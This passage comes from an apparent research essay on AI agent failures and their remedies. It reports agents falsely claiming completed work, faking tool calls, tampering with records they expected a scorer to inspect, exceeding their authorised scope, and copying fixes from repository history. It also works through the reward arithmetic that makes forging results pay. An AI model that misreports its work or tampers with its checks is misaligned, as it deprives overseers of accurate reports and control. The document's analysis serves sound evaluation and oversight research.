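Checking an agent's report against its trajectory works only if the trajectory is genuine. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls, which a reader could mistake for evidence of work that never took place.

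In the calculation above, forging a result lowers $q$, the chance that the grader catches the claim. Heavy penalties discourage false claims, but they also increase what an agent gains by forging results. Suppose an agent can reduce its chance of getting caught from 30% to 10%. Without a penalty, its expected reward for a false claim rises from 0.7 to 0.9. With a penalty of 4, it rises from −0.5 to 0.5, a gain five times as large. Developers who penalise false claims heavily also need to keep the tests and the record out of the agent's reach.

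In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test based on this incident that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. The test measures whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, but an agent that does so can still misreport its work. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, as saying he is not encouraged when specific misbehaviours drop from a high rate to almost zero. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

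### Mistakes in checking

Many false claims may be errors of verification rather than dishonesty. An agent that calls a refund tool, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that the refund is on its way has some reason to believe this, even if it refunded the wrong order. In Thinkingbox, the collection of business tasks, Li and colleagues found that about 10% of failures on average ended with a wrong change to the database, sometimes while the agent reported success. Their figures imply that such failures made up about 22% of all runs by o3-pro but less than 1% of runs by GPT-6 Astra, so honest mistakes of this kind seem to be rare in at least one strong model.

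The telecom tasks in Advani's study also fit this view. The simulated customer in those tasks can check the state of the system independently, and only 3% of failed runs ended in a false claim of success. A sincerely mistaken agent would learn of its mistake from such a customer, but so would an agent that claims success carelessly. Advani also warns that one domain with 15 false claims can't isolate the effect of the customer's checks.

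The false claims about file reviews are harder to explain as honest mistakes. An agent that has read 78 of 80 files could easily lose count, but Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents were losing count, they should also sometimes read every file and report that they had missed some. The researchers did not judge the reports of agents that had read every file, so the frequency of that opposite mistake is unknown.

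Delegation makes it harder for an agent to know what it has covered. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that take on part of the work. Requiring subagents made reviews more complete. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. This may be partly because the main agent trusts what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this tendency in Claude Opus 5.

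The line between poor checking and dishonesty is also less clear than it looks, because the same reward can produce both. Suppose an agent believes with probability $p$ that its work is correct, and a check that would settle the question costs $k$. If it claims success without checking, it earns $p + (1-p)(1-q-qc)$ on average. If it checks, then claims success or admits failure accordingly, it earns $p + (1-p)r - k$. Checking pays only if

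$$(1-p)\,\bigl[\,r - (1-q-qc)\,\bigr] > k.$$

The bracket is the reward for admitting a failure minus the reward for a false claim. If false claims get more reward, the bracket is negative, and the agent gains nothing from checking even when there is no penalty for it, because it would claim success either way. If admissions get more reward, a check is worth a limited effort. With $p = 0.8$, $r = 0.3$, $q = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, it is worth at most 0.06, or 12 steps at the penalty of 0.005 per step used earlier for early stopping. A real check is worth more because it also gives the agent a chance to repair the fault. Still, training that rewards false claims can teach an agent not to check, and its false claims will then seem like innocent oversights.

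### Whether better reasoning helps

Advani finds no sign that better reasoning prevents false claims by helping an agent notice that it has no evidence. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest share of false claims among its failures, at 79%. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. That reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in these runs, compared with 486 for the other models.

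This is weak evidence that reasoning makes matters worse. The other Qwen model in the study also had a very high share, so the cause may be something the two have in common. GPT-5.2, which can also reason at length, had the lowest share, at 13%. Isolating the effect would require running one model with its thinking mode on and off and counting the false claims per attempt, which neither Advani nor Smyth and colleagues did.

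General capability seems to help only indirectly, by letting a model finish more of its reviews and so leaving fewer gaps to misreport. Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, capability had no effect on how often models gave misleading reports of incomplete reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user in 56 of 100 runs and Luna in 75, but their rates among incomplete reviews were about the same, at 95% and 96%. A user of the better model therefore receives fewer misleading reports, but has no more reason to trust a report when the work is incomplete.

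### Training agents to admit failure

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes early tests of Codex, a coding agent that ran on a version of o3 adapted for software engineering. When a task was extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist, Codex would "often" claim to have completed it. Nolan's article uses the weaker word "sometimes".

OpenAI then built training environments with faults, such as missing key files or the wrong code repository for the task. Reinforcement learning penalised the model for results that did not match its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limitations and uncertainty. On artificial test cases of this kind, the agent correctly said that it couldn't complete the task 85% of the time, up from 15%.

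OpenAI raised $r$ and added a penalty $c$. Its $q$ was also unusually high, because developers who remove a file themselves know that any claim to have edited it is false. In ordinary work, they can't be that certain. The test cases also resembled those used in training. OpenAI does not say how often the trained model gave up on tasks it could have done.

The improvement does not seem to have carried over to tasks that are possible but tedious. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing this kind of training, yet the models falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 94%. The comparison is indirect because it involves different models and tasks, but it fits the pattern of the invented tool calls. An agent that has learned to report a missing file may not have learned to report that it skipped 40 files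 that were there.

Agent-specific training can therefore raise or lower the rate of false reports, depending on what it rewards. Training on outcomes helps indirectly if agents fail less often, as in Thinkingbox, but Li and colleagues don't give the rate of false reports before and after training. Training with a weak grader may do harm beyond false reports. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models that learned to exploit the rewards of coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed this misalignment in chat-like tests but not in tests that resembled agent work.

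Developers have begun to track misreporting in newer models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviours it looked for in GPT-5.6's coding work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't show how much of the fall, if any, is due to more accurate reports.

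Rewarding admissions has a cost of its own. Suppose again that an agent needs $n$ more steps, pays $\lambda$ for each, and has a probability $p$ of succeeding. If it admits failure now, it earns $r$. If it continues and admits failure only when it has to, it earns $p + (1-p)r - \lambda n$, so continuing pays only when

$$p\,(1-r) > \lambda n.$$

A reward for admitting failure is meant to discourage false claims of completion, but it can also make an agent stop early. If success earns 1 and each of the 40 remaining steps carries a penalty of 0.005, an admission reward of 0.5 raises the chance of success needed to justify continuing from 20% to 40%. OpenAI's training limits this problem by rewarding only correct admissions, which are easy to check when the developers made the task impossible themselves. On an ordinary hard task, the grader would have to determine whether the agent could still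 have succeeded.

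## Testing the claim that reasoning alone is not enough

Suppose a developer believes that better reasoning will never cure a certain agent failure, such as early stopping, and that only agent-specific training will. That belief rests on four premises:

1. The failure persists when only reasoning improves.
2. It does not persist merely because the tasks have become harder.
3. It becomes rarer when developers add agent-specific training and reasoning stays the same.
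4. No change to the harness makes it equally rare.

To show that early stopping persists as reasoning improves, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model that differ only in reasoning training, or one model with two lengths of thinking. They would give both versions the same tasks, so that harder tasks could not explain the result, and count early stops per attempt. They would then train another copy on agent runs and use mathematics and science problems to check that its general reasoning had not changed. No experiment can prove the premise about harnesses, because it covers every possible harness, but trying several good ones, including some designed to prevent early stopping, could make it plausible.

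Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion can be false. Suppose a model stops early in 30 of 100 attempts. More reasoning training alone reduces this to 28, a better harness alone to 27, and agent-specific training alone to 8, so every premise holds. But combining more reasoning training with the better harness might reduce it to 9, for example because the harness lists unfinished items and only a good reasoner uses the list. Agent-specific training would then be one remedy among others. A full test would try all eight combinations of the three changes, and no one seems to have published such a test for any agent failure.

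The evidence can also go out of date, because an experiment's result may not hold for models that reason better than the ones it tested. For example, self-conditioning did not shrink in larger models, but it disappeared when Qwen3 models could think before answering.

### Yandex's models with and without tool data

The most direct support for the claim comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. It describes a model from the Russian technology company Yandex with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Yandex trained the model from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens of general data, lengthened its context in two further stages, and added a final stage of 280 billion tokens to develop reasoning.

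In Yandex's early experiments, the final training stage consisted of difficult reasoning problems and contained no tool use. The resulting model did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks after both received the same fine-tuning on agent tasks. Adding tool-use trajectories before the fine-tuning narrowed the gap substantially, and the new model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. The model with tool data also trained more stably and reached a higher level than the one without it during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

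Yandex gives no figures for these comparisons, so readers can't judge how large the gap was or how much of it closed. Qwen also had different developers, architecture and training data, which may have included agent runs. Any of these could explain its lead. Size probably doesn't, since Qwen has fewer parameters in total and about as many active ones. The comparison between Yandex's own models is more informative, but it is unclear whether they had the same amount of training apart from the tool data.

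Yandex also fine-tuned all of these models on agent tasks before testing them. The experiment therefore compares models first exposed to tool use during fine-tuning with models exposed to it earlier. Earlier exposure seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show how a reasoning model behaves without any agent training, or which failures that training repairs.

### What the final stage changed

Yandex also compared checkpoints of its released model from before and after the final training stage, again after giving both the same fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of tasks each checkpoint solved in a single attempt.

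| Benchmark | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Tau2 (customer service) | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| VitaBench (dealing with users and services) | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 31.0 | 54.2 |

We can't attribute these gains to either reasoning data or agent data alone, because the comparison changes both together. The abstract describes the stage as one for "reasoning and agentic interaction", and the conclusion lists tool-use trajectories among its data. If the stage had trained only reasoning, the gains would be strong evidence against the claim.

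Some evidence suggests that better reasoning accounts for much of the improvement in software repair. The whole stage added 23 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, whereas in a separate experiment, Yandex added software-engineering data, including agent runs, and gained about 3 points on a software evaluation. The whole stage also raised the share of Codeforces programming problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, from 23.3% to 68.9%. A model that improves this much at programming should repair more bugs even if it is no better at using tools. However, the 3-point gain may come from a different benchmark, and other tool-use data may have contributed to the 23-point gain.

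Function calling improved only slightly, which suggests that reasoning helps a model solve problems but hardly helps it write correct calls. But the tool-use data in the stage didn't improve function calling much either. Both checkpoints had already learned to call functions during fine-tuning, so they may have had little left to learn.

Total scores can't show whether the model sent fewer malformed calls, stopped early less often or made fewer false reports. Results from repeated attempts give at most a hint of what kind of improvement occurred. Before the stage, the model solved 93.1% of Tau2 tasks at least once in four attempts but only 69.1% in a single attempt, so its main weakness there was inconsistency. On VitaBench, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 36.5% to 52.0%, so the stage seems to have helped the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

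### More thinking with the same model

Many models now let users set the reasoning effort. Comparing effort settings keeps the weights, tasks and harness the same, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports such comparisons for four models on benchmarks that included coding, web browsing and customer service. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, more reasoning produced equal or lower accuracy.

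The abstract says that more effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", but the 21 runs it counts include ties, where accuracy did not change. The test was also mild, since "high" effort for the three Anthropic models meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, compared with no reasoning at all. The result shows that a moderate amount of reasoning did not reliably help agents in 2025.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that more effort often raised a model's total score, but that the model also failed some tasks it had solved with less. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high effort to the next setting up, it solved five Terminal-Bench tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. The researchers ran each task only once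 per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance, so the losses are weak evidence that extra thinking harms an agent.

A flat score can also mean that the task is too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels on two software tasks. It received full marks on one, and the two points missing on the other turned out to be caused by faults in the grader, so it had earned full marks on both tasks.

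Sun and colleagues also found that effort changes how agents work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the repository's history can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent improvement in problem-solving was copying.

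Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. More checks should make unchecked claims of success rarer, but the checks can miss important problems. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it checked more and deleted a commit it was supposed to keep.

*SWE-Test* (2026) comes closer to testing a particular failure because it counts failures by type at each effort level. Its agents must find security flaws by working out inputs that trigger them. The table combines GLM-5.1's runs with and without feedback.

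| Outcome | Low effort (120 runs) | High effort (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation failure | 39 | 37 |
| Construction failure | 62 | 49 |
| Success | 19 | 34 |

With more thinking, the agent failed less often to construct the right input, but its rate of navigation failures, which presumably means never reaching the relevant code, hardly changed. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap in successes this large about three times in 100, so the overall gain is probably real. The split between the two kinds of failure is less certain, but it suggests that reasoning can reduce one kind and not the other, a difference that a single total would not show.

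Extra thinking may also fail to reduce overconfident reporting. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents often reported better results than the evaluation found, and there was no sign that higher effort helped. In one condition, 83% of Claude Code's runs were overconfident. The comparison is only descriptive because the agents tested their own work in different ways.

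### When thinking gets in the way

Extra thinking on a mathematics problem uses little besides tokens, but during an agent run it can also use up the steps the agent needs to act. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved five models, made no significant difference to four, and harmed Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini got stuck in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps in 91.9% of its failed attempts.

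Comparing different models in the same study would have been misleading, because models that reasoned more tended to do worse. We can therefore learn little about the effect of reasoning by comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated model.

Long reasoning can also fill the context. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to train other models, and GPT-5.1 Codex-Max scored 17.2 at high reasoning effort and 19.7 at medium. The researchers attribute the lower score to context compaction, which became more frequent because high effort used almost twice as many tokens. They didn't test this explanation, and the medium scores varied so widely that the difference could be noise. The later GPT-5.3 Codex scored better at high effort than at medium.

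In a real-time environment, the situation can change while an agent is still reasoning, so its action may come too late. *LOLPlay* (2026) had agents play the video game League of Legends in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at both low and medium effort and 6 at high effort. Delay is an obvious possible cause, but the study doesn't separate it from other effects of the effort setting. The three-task difference could also be due to chance.

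Reasoning can also reduce the number of steps an agent takes. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Without reasoning, the agent apparently needed more trial and error.

None of these comparisons tests reasoning without agent-specific training. Current commercial models have almost certainly had such training, which can affect what the effort setting does. Sun and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that exceeded a token budget, counting the text of tool calls as well as the reasoning. A higher setting may therefore make a model act differently as well as think longer.

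### Agent training that fails when the tools change

If agent-specific training is the remedy, its benefits should survive a change of tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on simple address lookups and calculations in a simulated environment. Both came close to perfect with familiar tools. The researchers then changed the environment in several ways:

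- A tool kept its familiar name, but its new description said not to use it.
- The environment reported that a tool was obsolete and named a replacement.
- Two tools swapped places, so that the agent had to call the formerly later one first.
- A tool that the agent needed failed permanently, and there was no alternative.

In the last case, the agent should have said that it could not complete the task. The table shows how the imitation-trained copy performed after 800 training steps. The first three rows give the change in accuracy from the ordinary tasks, in percentage points. The last column gives the results for a copy also trained with disturbances such as changed feedback, renamed tools and unrecoverable errors.

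| Change | Before tool training | Ordinary training | Training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool forbidden | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Tool replaced | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Permanent failure, share of correct refusals | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The original model lost less accuracy than the trained copy, perhaps partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. The refusal rates don't have this problem and show that ordinary training almost eliminated an ability the model started with.

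The copy trained by reinforcement learning handled most changes better, especially when the environment named a replacement tool. It still did badly when the order was reversed, and it rarely refused impossible tasks. After a permanent failure, the imitation-trained copy carried on as if the tool had worked, while the reinforcement-trained copy often recognised that the tool was unavailable but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed on the assumption that every task has a solution, which would also explain why the SynTool-trained model called tools it did not have.

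Training with disturbances provides some of the clearest evidence that agent-specific practice can repair particular failures. The researchers kept the model and environment the same, added no reasoning training, and tested each kind of disturbance separately. Training on examples with unrecoverable errors raised correct refusals to 99.2%, but accuracy still fell 36.5 points when a tool was replaced. Training on examples with changed feedback reduced that loss to 3.2 points, but the model correctly refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks.

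However, the disturbances in training resembled those in the test. Both included permanent failures with no alternative and messages redirecting the agent to another tool. The model was also small and the tasks simple, so the results may not carry over to work where nobody knows in advance what will change.

Reasoning may help agents cope with tools that change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in episodes of five tasks, with both stable and changing tools. With changing tools and no retraining, it completed 2 of 20 episodes at its lowest reasoning setting and 18 of 20 at its highest. More reasoning led to fewer failed searches, but there was no sign that the agent had found the more efficient way to recover.

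The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that reasoning would have fixed the agents that Lv and colleagues trained. They do suggest that practice and reasoning can complement each other, since practice teaches a routine and reasoning helps an agent adapt when the routine no longer works.

### Where reasoning ends and agent skill begins

Agent-specific training can also improve reasoning, because a recorded run contains the model's thoughts as well as its tool calls, and reinforcement learning strengthens both when the run succeeds. If the model then stops early less often, it may be reasoning better about what remains to be done. But better general reasoning is an unlikely explanation if the model's scores on problems without tools stay the same.

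In the separate tests by Lv and colleagues, practice with unrecoverable errors taught the model to refuse and did little else, whereas a general improvement in reasoning should have reduced several failures at once. The model may still have learned to reason better about that one situation, which is hard to distinguish from learning an agent skill.

Another objection is that many agent failures begin with bad reasoning. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, nearly half of first mistakes were in reasoning or planning, so better reasoning would probably help. This is a good argument against the claim that it never does, but it doesn't show which remedy works best for a given mistake.

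Loose definitions can also make the claim untestable. If "reasoning" means choosing the right action from everything the model can read, then perfect reasoning would by definition prevent nearly every avoidable failure. If "agent skill" means whatever better reasoning fails to fix, then reasoning can never be enough. Researchers can avoid this by defining each term by the kind of training involved and counting failures after each kind.

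The word "enough" can also be ambiguous. Zhu and Cai call reasoning and tool use "necessary but not sufficient" for agents, partly because better reasoning doesn't determine what a tool is allowed to do or whether its output is accurate. That is true, but agent-specific training doesn't determine those things either. Their point supports using good permissions and independent checks, without showing which kind of training a model needs.

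Even with careful definitions, the boundary is blurred. Yandex made some of its tool-use trajectories by converting ordinary text that described several steps. A model that has never been trained on an agent run may therefore have been trained on a lot of text about how people carry out such tasks.

### What withholding agent training would achieve

Advancing reasoning while withholding agent-specific training works only if the gap between reasoning and agent performance is large and hard for others to close. Yandex's experiments suggest that some of the gap remains after fine-tuning, but without figures we can't tell how much protection it would give.

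People who can use a model only through its developer's service can still put it in a harness, which would overcome some weaknesses of a model that has not practised with tools. For example, constrained output can prevent unparseable calls, and a good harness can give the model useful feedback. In *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 25.0% of low-effort runs with feedback and 6.7% without it. Kapoor and colleagues found that harnesses built for a particular task beat a general one in 20 of 24 comparisons on two benchmarks. The models tested probably had agent training, so a model without it might gain less. The developer can also monitor use of the service and restrict long automated runs.

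Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning, but before its final reasoning and tool-use stage, Yandex's model already solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 69.1% of Tau2. Fine-tuning can also take little data. Yu and colleagues used about 3,000 recorded runs to get their small model using tools again. But narrow training has limits, since the agents that Lv and colleagues trained on 6,050 examples did well with familiar tools and badly when the tools changed.

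Training a more adaptable agent requires more varied practice. When Yandex generated artificial databases for its model to work in, covering more subject areas helped more than adding similar tasks in the same areas. This variety is harder to produce with few resources, but much of the work can be automated. Yandex's pipeline generated the environments, tasks and grading rules, and produced 7 billion tokens of agent runs. As long as capable agents are available elsewhere, people can also use them to generate training runs, even if one developer decides to withhold agent training.

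Withholding agent-specific training could also make accidents more likely when people use the model as an agent anyway. Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems alone made a model more likely to fail when it lacked the tool it needed. A strong reasoner that hasn't practiced handling tool failures might therefore be less capable of long autonomous work and less trustworthy when someone attempts it. Developers could leave long autonomous runs out of training but still teach the model to report missing tools and permanent failures, though this would be a limited form of agent-specific training.

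Before relying on such a restriction, a developer could try to undo it by fine-tuning the reasoning model on increasing amounts of agent data and testing it in several harnesses, with some tools it had not seen in training. If a few thousand runs closed most of the gap, withholding agent training would offer little protection once the weights were public. If closing it took billions of tokens from many different environments, the restriction would at least make misuse slower and more expensive.
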